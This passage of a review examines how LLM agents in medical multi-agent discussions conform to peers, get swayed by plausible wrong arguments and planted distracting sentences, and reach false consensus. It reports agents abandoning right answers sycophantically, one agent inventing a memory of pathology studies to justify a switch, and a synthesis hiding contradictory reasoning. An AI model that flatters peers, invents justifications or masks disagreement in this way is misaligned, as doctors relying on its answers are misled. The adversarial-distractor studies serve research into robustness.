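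The effect of discussion also depended heavily on the task, although the agents' interests were the same throughout. Without the promise, seven of the ten groups did worse after discussion than before it on general knowledge, but only four did on school maths. A group of one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral agent gained 5.6 points on general knowledge and lost 1.2 on commonsense questions.

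### Competition, cooperation and switching on MedQA

Fang and colleagues compared four protocols on the same 200 medical questions from MedQA. In MAD the agents must debate, in ReConcile they hold a round table and vote, in CAMEL they simply cooperate, and in BEACOF they switch between modes. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Base model | Forced debate | Round table | Cooperation | Switching |
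|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 | 44.8 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.2 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.8 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 |

Forced debate was the worst protocol with every model. With Gemma, it scored only about seven points higher than answering D to every question would have. The gain of over 24 points in mixed settings, which the paper lists among its main contributions, is measured against forced debate.

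Switching scored the same as plain cooperation with Llama, one percentage point higher with Gemma (two questions out of 200) and a fraction of a point lower with Qwen. Fang and colleagues call this "statistical parity" and argue that BEACOF's advantage is doing well in all three of their settings, while each fixed protocol does badly in at least one. That is a fair argument for a general-purpose system, but a hospital that only wants diagnoses could use plain cooperation, which is simpler.

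The sample is too small to reveal a modest advantage. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about five points either way for an accuracy near 85% and about seven near 52%. Comparing two protocols on the same questions is somewhat more precise. If one protocol is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the questions, a gap of about four points would be distinguishable from chance. Forced debate trails cooperation by 13 to 23 points, well beyond that gap, but a difference of a few points in either direction between switching and cooperation could go undetected.

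Repeating the experiment on the same questions doesn't help with this, and the figures seem to be averages of fewer runs than the five the paper reports. An average of five runs of 200 questions must be a multiple of 0.1%, but the unrounded figure for cooperation with Qwen is 84.83%. Most of the MedQA figures fit three runs, and those for the round table fit two. With Gemma, the two round-table runs would have scored 53% and 58%, so the round table's tie with switching means little. The round table was also at a disadvantage because ReConcile was designed for agents running on different models, and here they all ran on the same one.

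A more serious gap is that the comparison doesn't include a single model working alone, so we can't tell from the table whether cooperation and switching improve accuracy. They are very useful if Qwen3 30B gets 75% of these questions right by itself, but if it gets about 85%, they add nothing and only avoid the damage that forced debate does.

In the mock trials, by contrast, the agents' roles really are opposed. With Qwen, cooperating agents identified the right criminal charge in 78.0% of cases, compared with 96.3% for forced debate and 94.3% for switching. Gemma's results were similar, but with Llama forced debate did slightly worse than cooperation. The forced debate used AgentsCourt, a system built for legal cases, which may account for some of its success. But BEACOF's switching did nearly as well without AgentsCourt, so competition itself probably helped. This fits the payoff argument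 quite well, since opposing counsel have a reason to look for whatever the other side has left out, and a court needs to hear both sides. Agents making a diagnosis don't have to be opponents to bring up the toe, because they all want the same diagnosis.

### What hostile instructions change

Forced debate could do harm by changing what agents believe or only what they write. Qian measured these effects separately, using models from 2026. In groups of two or three, each agent first answered a question alone, and then the agents replied to each other's arguments. For each reply, an agent received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to test every position and not agree without a good reason, or no instruction about tone. It then stated how far it agreed with its peer and gave its current answer.

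The instructions strongly affected what the agents wrote. Depending on the group, agents strongly agreed with their peer in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions but only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. With no instruction, the figure was 65% to 92%, so these models are agreeable by default. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly agreed with reservations, while groups of models from different companies more often disagreed. Agents strongly disagreed in only nine of 7,797 replies.

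At the end of a discussion, agents still chose their original option in 92% to 97% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show that hostility is harmless or useless, because most discussions mixed the three tones. In some cases, the agents also agreed from the start and had no reason to change. For example, two agents argued about why to reject the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls, but both had completely disagreed with it before the discussion.

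In a further experiment that better isolates the effect of opposition, Qian restarted existing discussions between models from different companies from a chosen point and secretly instructed one agent to oppose its peer's main conclusion. The peer then disagreed in 76% of its replies, up from 26% in the original discussions. But it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention, a difference of about four cases in 300. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, became less sure of its reasons but kept its answer. When asked to rate its own earlier statement from 1 to 7, it gave an average of 5.5 after reading the forced objection and 6.8 after reading neutral filler of similar length.

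A heated discussion in a diagnostic group therefore isn't evidence that the agents are reconsidering. Opposition might be more effective in medicine, though, because all 50 questions were matters of opinion. An agent can hear a good argument about university education and reasonably keep its view, but an upturned toe is a fact about the patient that an SMN1 mutation can't explain. Qian describes one agent that did change its answer, after its peer pointed out that people ordinarily read the survey question in a way it had not considered.

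## How agents respond to a peer's plausible wrong answer

The agents in Qian's discussions rarely gave up an opinion, but agents often change their answers to factual questions. Peers aren't always the cause, because a language model may also answer differently when asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by asking agents the same questions again, with and without their peers' answers.

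The study gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro to five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each agent first answered alone. The five disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the researchers had full data for 1,040 of them, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered each of these questions again under three conditions, in separate runs that all started from its first answer. In one run it saw only its own answer and a request to reconsider. In another it also saw the four peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and their reasoning.

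### Changes with and without peers

In 37% of the pairs, the agent changed its answer without any information about its peers. The rate is high partly because the sample contains only disputed questions, on which GPT-4o was evidently unsure. The wording of the request also affects how often agents change their answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 16.7% of their answers when asked to "reconsider" and 8.8% when asked to answer again. A study that attributes every change of answer to the discussion will therefore overstate the influence of peers.

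The other 3,277 answers stayed the same when agents were asked to reconsider. When agents could see their peers' answers, they changed 29.3% of these to a peer's answer. The rate was almost the same on the exam's health questions, at 29.5%. Even some of these changes were probably due to chance. An agent that keeps its answer after one request might change it after a second, and when a copy of GPT-4o changes its answer, it is likely to choose one that another copy has also given.

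Peer adoption means changing to an answer that a peer has given. It is harmful if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one and beneficial if it does the reverse. The table sorts answer changes by direction. The first row includes every change after a request to reconsider, and the other two include only peer adoptions.

| When the agent first changed its answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
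|---|---|---|---|
| When asked to reconsider alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only when it saw peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only when it also saw their reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Changes from a wrong answer to a right one clearly outnumber the reverse when agents reconsider alone, but only slightly when they see their peers' answers. Among the agents that changed their answer only after reading their peers' reasoning, slightly more lost a right answer than gained one, though the difference of 20 could be due to chance.

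DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% of its answers on MMLU-Pro when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Beneficial adoption was at least as common as harmful adoption in all eight combinations of models and question sets that Hao, Wu and colleagues tested, but the difference was statistically significant only in the main experiment.

### When one of the peers is right

These counts understate how well agents use their peers, because an agent can't adopt a right answer that nobody has given. For 49% of the 1,811 wrong answers that remained after reconsideration, none of the four peers had given the right answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues also compared right agents with wrong agents that had at least one right peer, adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. In this comparison, wrong agents were somewhat more likely to adopt the right answer than right agents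 were to adopt a wrong one. The rates were 33% and 24% when agents saw only the peers' answers, and 40% and 32% when they also saw the peers' reasoning.

That advantage doesn't extend to agents that stand alone. The table shows the unadjusted rates when agents could read their peers' reasoning.

| Peers sharing the agent's first answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer |
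|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| One | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Two | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The top left figure covers 98 cases in which an agent was right and no peer agreed with it. In the ALS case, this would be the one agent that has taken the upturned toe into account. Nearly all of these agents abandoned the right answer. When such agents saw their peers' answers without the reasoning, 68% abandoned it, so the arguments for the wrong answers made agents more likely to switch.

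Agents show a similar pattern on medical questions. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three agents in specialist roles answer questions from MedQA and a Vietnamese medical exam independently, then read a summary of all three analyses and answer again. When two agents shared a wrong answer and the third had the right one, the third switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the model and the exam. The researchers did not plant any of the wrong answers.

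An agent might switch to its peers' answer because it has checked that answer and found it better, or because several peers hold it, which is deference. Hao, Wu and colleagues tested how the number of peers holding an answer affects an agent. They took 250 questions that the agent had got wrong and used the answer key to set the answers its four peers appeared to give. The agent saw none of the peers' reasoning.

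| Peers with the right answer | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

The agents seem to have mostly deferred to their peers rather than checked each proposed answer against the question. One right peer against three wrong ones added only 8.4 percentage points, while a second right peer added 47.2. If the agents had checked each answer, a single right peer should have helped nearly as much as three.

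Deference is reasonable for an agent that is unsure, and agents seem to defer most when they have reason to be unsure. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), six models that could usually solve the tasks conformed to a group 10.4% of the time. By comparison, people conformed 32% of the time in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which they compared the lengths of lines after everyone else had given the same wrong answer. Each of the study's twelve models tended to conform most on the tasks it found hardest. But copies of a model find the same questions hard, so an agent working with copies of itself is most likely to follow its peers when they are least reliable.

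Reading peers' reasoning improved individual agents' answers but not the group's. On the disputed questions, agents that read their peers' reasoning were right 45.9% of the time, against 42.2% for agents that reconsidered alone. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy can rise without changing the vote because many of the corrected agents were already outvoted by peers who were right. If three agents correctly answer SOD1 and two answer SMN1, correcting the two raises the share of right answers from 60% to 100%, but the group's answer is SOD1 either way.

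### What a plausible argument adds

Hao, Wu and colleagues ran the closest test of how agents react to a distractor. They used a single peer and a fixed wrong answer, and varied only how the peer presented it. The peer gave the answer alone, asserted that it was correct, added generic text that didn't engage with the question (such as "fits the overall context"), or added a specific, plausible but wrong argument. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

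| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer, asserted to be correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer with generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer with a specific wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

One of the specific arguments is that a young woman with tender sinuses, fluid behind the eardrum and enlarged tonsils has an immune disorder. The reasons given are that the illness affects several neighbouring areas and has lasted a week, and that she doesn't smoke and has no allergies that might explain it. The argument is persuasive because it is based on the patient's own findings, but an ordinary cold can cause the same findings.

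These rates are a poor guide to ordinary discussions, because the researchers drew the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of abandoning a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning. The prompt also told the agent that its previous answer had been the right one, but this was true in only 253 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally given the same answer that the peer proposed. Choosing cases for GPT-4o's weaknesses probably explains part of the gap between it and the other two models, which were tested on the same cases.

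The peer still influences the answer. In another version of the experiment, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 8.2% of cases when no peer suggested it and in 63.6% when a peer suggested it without any argument.

A specific argument persuaded all three models more often than generic text did, although it was also longer, which may account for some of the effect. Compared with a bare answer, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to, as if an empty argument counted against the answer. This reaction shows that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has some ability to judge reasons, but a well-written wrong argument still persuaded it more often than a bare answer did.

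### Several peers pushing one distractor

Two peers who give the same wrong answer can persuade an agent without giving any reasons. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) tested this on MedQA with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. When one peer gave an arbitrary wrong option, the agent adopted it in none of 20 cases. When two peers gave the same wrong option, the agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, including 12 where it had been right on its own. Agents also adopted 42% of answers when peers stated them confidently and 14% of the same answers when peers hedged.

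On harder questions, agents adopted a peer's wrong answer 12 percentage points more often when the peer's argument drew on the vignette than when it was generic. One peer with a vignette-based argument was about as persuasive as two peers without one. An agent in a group may face several peers and a vignette-based argument at once, since the wrong answer that attracts several agents is usually the one with the strongest argument for it.

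Agents that are already wrong can also converge on a shared mistake. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that when all the peers agreed on one wrong option, 56.8% of initially wrong answers moved to it. When the peers didn't agree on one wrong option, only about 20% moved to a different wrong answer. The paper's title seems to contradict the main result of Hao, Wu and colleagues, that agents are easier to correct than to mislead. But their lone agents were also easier to mislead, so much of the disagreement may be due to how many peers oppose the agent.

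Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested how models respond to repeated messages from a single persuader. For each MMLU-Pro question, GPT-4o-mini first picked the most plausible distractor. A model that had answered correctly then received three messages in a row arguing for that distractor, while a model that had answered wrongly received three arguing for the right answer. The messages used evidence, logic, expert opinion, emotion or plain repetition, and the table averages over all of these.

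| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy over all the questions fell from 55.9% to 27.3% under misleading persuasion. It kept 49% of its right answers, although the paper at one point gives that share as 27.3%. For a diagnostic group, the gap between the two columns is what matters. Llama accepted nearly everything, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the persuader was right. GPT-4o was noticeably more selective, though it still gave up about half its right answers.

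The quality of the argument mattered less than one might hope. Across these questions and a set on safety, the two GPT models abandoned 32% of their right answers when the peer simply repeated the wrong one, and 41% when it appealed to evidence. For the seven smaller open models, repetition worked at least as well as any argument. However, none of these models had a second peer to argue the other side, as an agent in a real discussion might.

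### Shared false memories

A wrong answer can also outlast the discussion if an agent carries a summary of the discussion into later work. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, compare this with the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. They tested 13 models on 4,838 questions from a general reasoning benchmark. Peers argued for the most plausible wrong answer, either as an ordinary group or in scripted roles. In the scripted version, one peer proposed the wrong answer, others added invented details, agreed or posed as an expert, and the last expressed doubt before being persuaded. The tested agent answered either immediately or later, when it had only its own summary of the conversation.

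| Model | Ordinary group, at once | Ordinary group, later | Scripted roles, at once | Scripted roles, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% | 55.6% |

The table gives the share of right answers that each model lost. Stronger models generally lost a smaller share, but in the Qwen3 family, the largest model was slightly more vulnerable overall than the smallest. GPT-5 recovered almost completely once the conversation was over, which suggests that it had gone along with its peers without changing what it would answer on its own.

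Some figures in the last column are doubtful. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong on its own. If it lost only 1.7% of its right answers, its error rate could not have exceeded about 19%, but the paper gives 39.3%. The figures for several other models conflict in the same way. The figure for GPT-5's recovery after talking to an ordinary group doesn't have this problem.

Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. The model changed 35% of its right answers to wrong ones in an ordinary group and 42% in a group with scripted roles. One question asked about the usual cause of death in a disease that gradually turns muscle into bone. The model correctly chose lung disease. Five peers then argued that patients who can't move get infections, which can lead to septicemia. This is true of immobile patients in general,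 but septicemia isn't the usual cause of death in this disease. The model switched to septicemia, and its explanation began with an invented memory of learning this "during my studies in pathology". The explanation mentions the colleagues' agreement only later, so a doctor who read just the beginning wouldn't know that the answer came from the group.

### Measuring sycophancy

Researchers often call this behaviour sycophancy, a word they first used for models that flatter their users. Yao and colleagues define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. They measure its effect with the disagreement collapse rate, which is the share of cases that fail to end in agreement on the right answer, among those where the agents disagree at the start and at least one is right. The name is a little misleading, because the rate also counts groups that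 still disagree at the end. Without a judge, the rate for pairs of agents was 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro and 80% to 86% on commonsense questions. For groups of three, it was 27% to 37% and 43% to 52%.

Two further measures track how often a single agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement and how much it echoes others without reasoning independently. GPT-5-mini scores the echoing from 0 to 100 after reading the transcript. On commonsense questions, the two measures were strongly correlated (0.90). Yao and colleagues conclude that agents abandon right answers because they agree superficially with others.

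Part of this correlation comes from how sycophancy is scored. The scoring instructions list changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy, and an agent that abandons a right answer has usually changed it to match others. A better test would also score agents that moved from wrong to right. If they echoed their peers just as much, the score would be measuring general deference, which helps when the peers are right. The score also can't show why an agent changed its answer, since one that agreed to keep harmony and one that found the argument for SMN1 convincing may write very similar messages.

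### Why telling agents to think for themselves doesn't help

Warning agents against following the group can make them much less likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. On hard MedQA questions, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues cut the adoption of wrong answers from 64% to 12% by framing the discussion as a critical review. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to rely on its own knowledge first and to demand proof before changing its mind, and its losses to scripted roles on the medical questions fell from 42% to 15%. Both figures cover only cases where the peers are wrong, so an agent that ignored its peers entirely would score perfectly on both.

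Hao, Wu and colleagues counted both helpful and harmful cases of agents adopting a peer's answer. They first built a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt an answer, using only information available before the discussion, such as the agent's confidence and how many peers agreed with it. Given one agent that would adopt an answer and one that wouldn't, the model ranked the adopter higher about 80% of the time. It was much less accurate at identifying harmful adoption, scoring 66%. Guessing would score 50%.

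They then took the 20% of pairs most likely to involve adoption and instructed the agent to re-evaluate the question independently and change its answer only if it could identify a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong or incomplete. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1, and switches from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

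This happens because the instruction makes an agent less willing to change its answer but gives it no new information about who is right. Among the 960 adoptions in the main experiment, halving every kind of change would have preserved about 148 right answers and prevented about 175 corrections. Asking for a concrete reason doesn't solve the problem, because plausible wrong answers come with concrete reasons. An agent that favors SMN1, for example, can always cite the wasted forearm.

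The same instruction did help when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of switching, raising their accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. Every change the instruction prevents in that group is a mistake. However, a hospital could not select these agents without already knowing the diagnosis.

Training involves the same trade-off between resisting wrong arguments and accepting corrections. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist misleading arguments, and the share of right answers it abandoned on MMLU-Pro fell from 97% to 7%, but the share of mistakes it corrected also fell, from 99% to 14%. When they trained it on good corrections as well, it abandoned 74% and corrected 89%, so it was more selective than before training but still abandoned most of its right answers. Xu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained only to resist switched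 from a right answer to a wrong one 38.5% of the time when all its peers gave the same right answer. It had apparently learned to reject answers its peers agreed on. Adding examples of helpful peers to the training reduced this to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) suggests having an agent work through the question before it answers. An agent that has only its own answer and its peers' answers can favor one or the other, but it can't tell when to favor which. Working through the question gives it a third source of information, independent of its peers. This is plausible, and a diagnostic group would want its agents to do it, but it depends on the reasoning being sound. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, step-by-step reasoning that supported an early mistake made models more likely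 to keep it, even when every peer had the right answer.

### Sentences that mislead every agent

An agent can get a wrong answer from the vignette, which every agent reads, as well as from a peer. A distracting sentence is an irrelevant remark that researchers add to the vignette without changing the options or the right answer. It differs from a distractor, which is one of the answer options.

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added distracting sentences to MedQA questions to create MedDistractQA. GPT-4o wrote each sentence by taking a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong option and using it in a joke or metaphor, or applying it to someone other than the patient. In one question, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and red urine, and the examinee must identify the type of virus responsible. The added sentence compares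 the twisted plot of a mystery novel to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated this as a clue and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that this virus doesn't typically cause urinary infections. The likely cause is an adenovirus, which has double-stranded DNA.

Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of sentence added. Commercial models lost just under four points on average and general open models almost eleven. Models that did well on the original questions also tended to lose less accuracy, so the best current models may be less affected. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

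Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made the sentences much more effective. For their benchmark, MEDQA-TD, the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote up to eight sentences for each wrong option of a question. The researchers added each sentence to the question, had the same model answer, and kept the one that pushed it furthest towards a wrong option. Two doctoral students at a medical school checked 100 of the resulting questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the right answer.

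Nine other open models lost 19 to 32 points on these questions. The added sentence made them choose the option it was written to suggest 2.4 to 3.6 times as often. In one case, the right answer was smudge cells, which are burst white blood cells. The added sentence was about an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama 3.1 8B chose teardrop cells. When it reasoned step by step, it called the parrot a red herring and then used it as a clue, so an agent that calls something irrelevant in a discussion may still use it.

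Both studies tested models one at a time, so applying their results to groups is an inference. If five agents read the remark about the parrot, they could all make the same mistake without influencing one another. Their votes would then concentrate on teardrop cells, as they did on SMN1 in the strong distractor example. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 61.7% of the original questions and 40.7% of the altered ones. If its original mistakes were spread evenly over three wrong options, each option got about 13% of the answers. Tripling that share gives 38%, almost level with the 40.7% for the right answer. The wrong option would presumably be well ahead on the questions where the sentence is most effective.

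Using different models may not help much, because sentences chosen for their effect on GPT-OSS-120B also misled nine other models. Using copies of one model is worse. In experiments by Hao, Wu and colleagues, five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of 4,900 questions. If the model was right less than about 97% of the time, some of its mistakes must have been unanimous. Discussion could then make things worse, because an agent misled by the sentence about the parrot may write a sensible-looking argument for teardrop cells that never mentions the parrot. A peer that had ignored the original sentence would then have to resist a real medical argument.

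A method from Hong and colleagues partly fixes the problem of distracting sentences. They found that even when a sentence misled a model, the model's internal activity usually marked it as the one that fitted the case least. Their method finds the sentence with the most influence on the answer and blocks the model's attention to it if it also looks out of place. The three models they tried recovered 17 to 23 points on MEDQA-TD but lost about two points on ordinary questions. The method probably can't do the same for a good distractor. Unlike the parrot, which has nothing to do with the patient, the wasted forearm that suggests an SMN1 mutation is genuine evidence that the right diagnosis also has to explain.

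## Does agreement show that the evidence was checked?

If five agents read the sentence about the parrot and all choose teardrop cells, their doctor sees a unanimous answer that looks like five opinions. Perhaps none of the agents compared that answer with the patient's findings. The only way to find out is to read what they wrote before answering.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, did this on a large scale. Their audit, MedAgentAudit, covers MDAgents, MedAgents, MAC, ReConcile, ColaCare and HealthcareAgent. In ColaCare, doctor agents review a draft conclusion until they all accept it. In HealthcareAgent, reviewers check a single preliminary analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. Each system answered 100 questions from each of six sets. MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA consist of text, while PathVQA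 asks about pathology images and VQA-RAD and SLAKE ask about radiology scans. With four models per set, the audit included 14,400 runs. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or the much smaller Qwen3 8B.

To decide what to look for, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read 720 logs of other runs and describe the errors in how the agents worked together. Two clinical experts merged these descriptions into ten types of failure. Two experts then read another 360 logs and found no new type. Gemini 3 Flash audited each run without intervening, judging at fixed steps whether a particular failure had occurred.

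| Stage | Failure | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent invents or misreads a finding | 16.6% |
| | An agent ignores the image or other input it needs | 4.6% |
| Discussion | The system recruits the wrong specialists | 22.7% |
| | An agent gives generic reasoning instead of its specialty's | 42.7% |
| | An agent repeats earlier views without adding or correcting anything | 98.4% |
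| | Agents leave contradictory claims unresolved | 9.3% |
| Final answer | The system drops a correct minority answer | 5.1% |
| | The system trusts a role label instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| | The system overlooks contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| | The system reverses itself between rounds without new information | 18.5% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases the auditor checked for that failure, and a case counts once however often the failure occurs in it. MDAgents gave about 80% of its cases to a single agent, and the audit leaves these out. MDAgents never formed a group on MedQA with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

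### From an invented finding to a unanimous answer

In one PathVQA case, an agent chose the right option but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a scene from an operation. The agents built on this description in their discussion and ended up unanimously choosing the wrong option. Agreement had increased, but it was based on something that wasn't in the image.

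Invented or misread findings are mostly a problem with images. The auditor flagged them in 23% to 36% of cases in the image sets, 8.2% in MedXpertQA and 3.5% in MedQA. Across the text sets, the rate was 13.6% for groups running on Qwen3 8B and 1% to 3% for groups running on the three larger models. For a capable model answering MedQA, a distractor based on true findings, like the wasted forearm, is probably a bigger danger.

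Discussion is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the agents often just restated what had already been said. One PubMedQA question was about a study comparing ultrasound with surface landmarks for locating a vein. Ultrasound helped in 52 patients and made no difference in the other 188, so the right answer was "maybe". The reviewing agent kept citing the benefit to the 52 and never mentioned the 188. A reviewer did better in a discussion of a study on inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, pointing out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss the two in which the tube had gone into the gullet.

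When the agents still disagree, the system has to combine their views. In a case about a pelvic CT scan, two specialist agents kept answer A, but the system chose B, the answer from the agent labelled as a radiologist. The same model played every role, so the label didn't add any knowledge. Following the radiologist could be sensible in a hospital, where a radiologist has training that the other specialists lack.

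Following the majority can be just as bad as trusting an agent's role label. In a VQA-RAD case, the radiology agent correctly reported that the fluid-filled spaces in the brain were enlarged. Two other agents described them as normal, and the synthesis used their answer. Trusting the role label would have given the right answer here, but neither rule is a substitute for looking at the scan again.

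### The same answer for incompatible reasons

Agents can also choose the same answer while disagreeing about the patient. In a case that depended on how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, three specialists all chose option E but used incompatible staging rules. The agent that combined their reports described the differences as variations in terminology. At least one specialist must have used a wrong rule, but the final report did not show this.

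The same could happen with the ALS question. Suppose one agent chooses SOD1 because it has diagnosed ALS, while another has diagnosed spinal muscular atrophy and wrongly remembers SOD1 as its cause. Both agents would vote for the right answer, but only one would have diagnosed the right disease, and a doctor who then asked them about treatment would get two different replies.

Contradictions are more common on harder questions. The auditor found unresolved conflicts in 5.5% of MedQA cases and 11.9% of MedXpertQA cases. Qwen3 8B produced 62 of the 89 conflicts on MedQA, and for the other three models the rate rises more sharply, from 2.2% on MedQA to 9.1% on MedXpertQA. A group that rarely contradicts itself on licensing questions may therefore do so much more often on the difficult cases for which a doctor would want a second opinion.

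### What the percentages measure

The 98.4% repetition rate doesn't measure harm. An agent that checks the vignette, finds that the first answer was right and says so briefly may count as repeating it. The auditor flagged repetition in 99.0% of cases on MedQA, where the groups were right 89% of the time, and in 98.5% on MedXpertQA, where they were right 42% of the time. Because the rate barely changes between these two sets, a doctor can't use it to decide which answers to distrust. The rate is also high partly because one repetitive message is enough to flag a whole case; the auditor flagged 86.9% of individual steps.

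Zhu, Gu and colleagues also conclude that trust in role labels grows as a discussion goes on. The auditor flagged it in 35.3% of syntheses in the first round, 63.2% in the second and 68.8% in the third. The loss of correct minority answers also rose, from 3.8% to 17.4% and then 18.8%. However, the rounds contain different cases because these systems stop when the agents agree. There were 4,802 syntheses in the first round, 310 in the second and 96 in the third. Of MAC's 2,395 cases, 235 went past the first round.

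The cases that continue to later rounds are mostly contested, and the synthesis can drop a correct minority answer only when agents disagree. If agents disagreed in a fifth of first-round cases, and the synthesis dropped a correct minority answer in 18.75% of those, the overall first-round rate would be 3.75%, which matches the observed rate. The later rounds may therefore be no worse at handling disagreement. To show that they are worse, the researchers would have to follow the same contested cases from round to round and count the wrong minority answers that the system rightly dropped, just as harmful adoption has to be weighed against beneficial adoption.

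The auditor makes mistakes too. For each type of failure, medical experts judged 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had not, without knowing its verdicts. They rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found six failures it had missed. The table uses these results to correct four of the rates. For example, the experts upheld 13 of the 20 flags for trusting a role label, so the true rate per step is probably nearer 27.0% × 13/20, or 17.5%.

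| Failure | Steps flagged | Flags upheld | Failures among unflagged steps | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or misread finding | 10.4% | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 15.7% |
| Repetition | 86.9% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 75.2% |
| Trust in a role label | 27.0% | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 17.5% |
| Dropped correct minority | 4.7% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3.3% |

The same scaling lowers the headline figure from 28.8% of cases to about 19%. The correction is rough, because with only 20 flags, the share experts would uphold could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. For invented findings, the correction raises the rate, since two missed failures in 20 unflagged steps would mean many more among the thousands that nobody checked. The experts also often disagreed with each other about role labels, with agreement of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

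I also suspect that the auditor was biased toward groups running on its own model, which this check can't rule out. Gemini 3 Flash was both the auditor and one of the models under audit. On VQA-RAD, the Gemini groups and the GLM-4.6V groups were equally accurate, at about 75%, but the auditor flagged invented findings in 15% of the Gemini groups' cases and 44% of the GLM groups'. GLM may describe images in more detail and so make more mistakes. But an auditor that misreads a scan in the same way as the agents won't flag their mistake, which would be another case of correlated errors.

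### Do flagged failures lead to wrong answers?

The most direct test would compare the accuracy of flagged and unflagged cases, but the paper doesn't report this. It does report the accuracy of each system and of a single model answering the same questions. The table shows these accuracies averaged over the four models used for each set.

| System | Invented findings | Trust in role labels | MedQA accuracy | MedXpertQA accuracy | Accuracy on all six sets |
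|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | – | – | 90.3% | 40.5% | 73.7% |
| ColaCare | 15.9% | 31.7% | 90.0% | 44.5% | 74.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | 10.9% | 10.6% | 87.0% | 40.0% | 70.2% |
| MAC | 21.1% | 25.2% | 89.5% | 42.3% | 74.3% |
| MDAgents | 15.5% | 19.3% | 89.8% | 41.5% | 74.0% |
| MedAgents | 17.8% | 49.4% | 90.5% | 43.0% | 73.3% |
| ReConcile | 17.7% | – | 89.5% | 41.3% | 73.6% |

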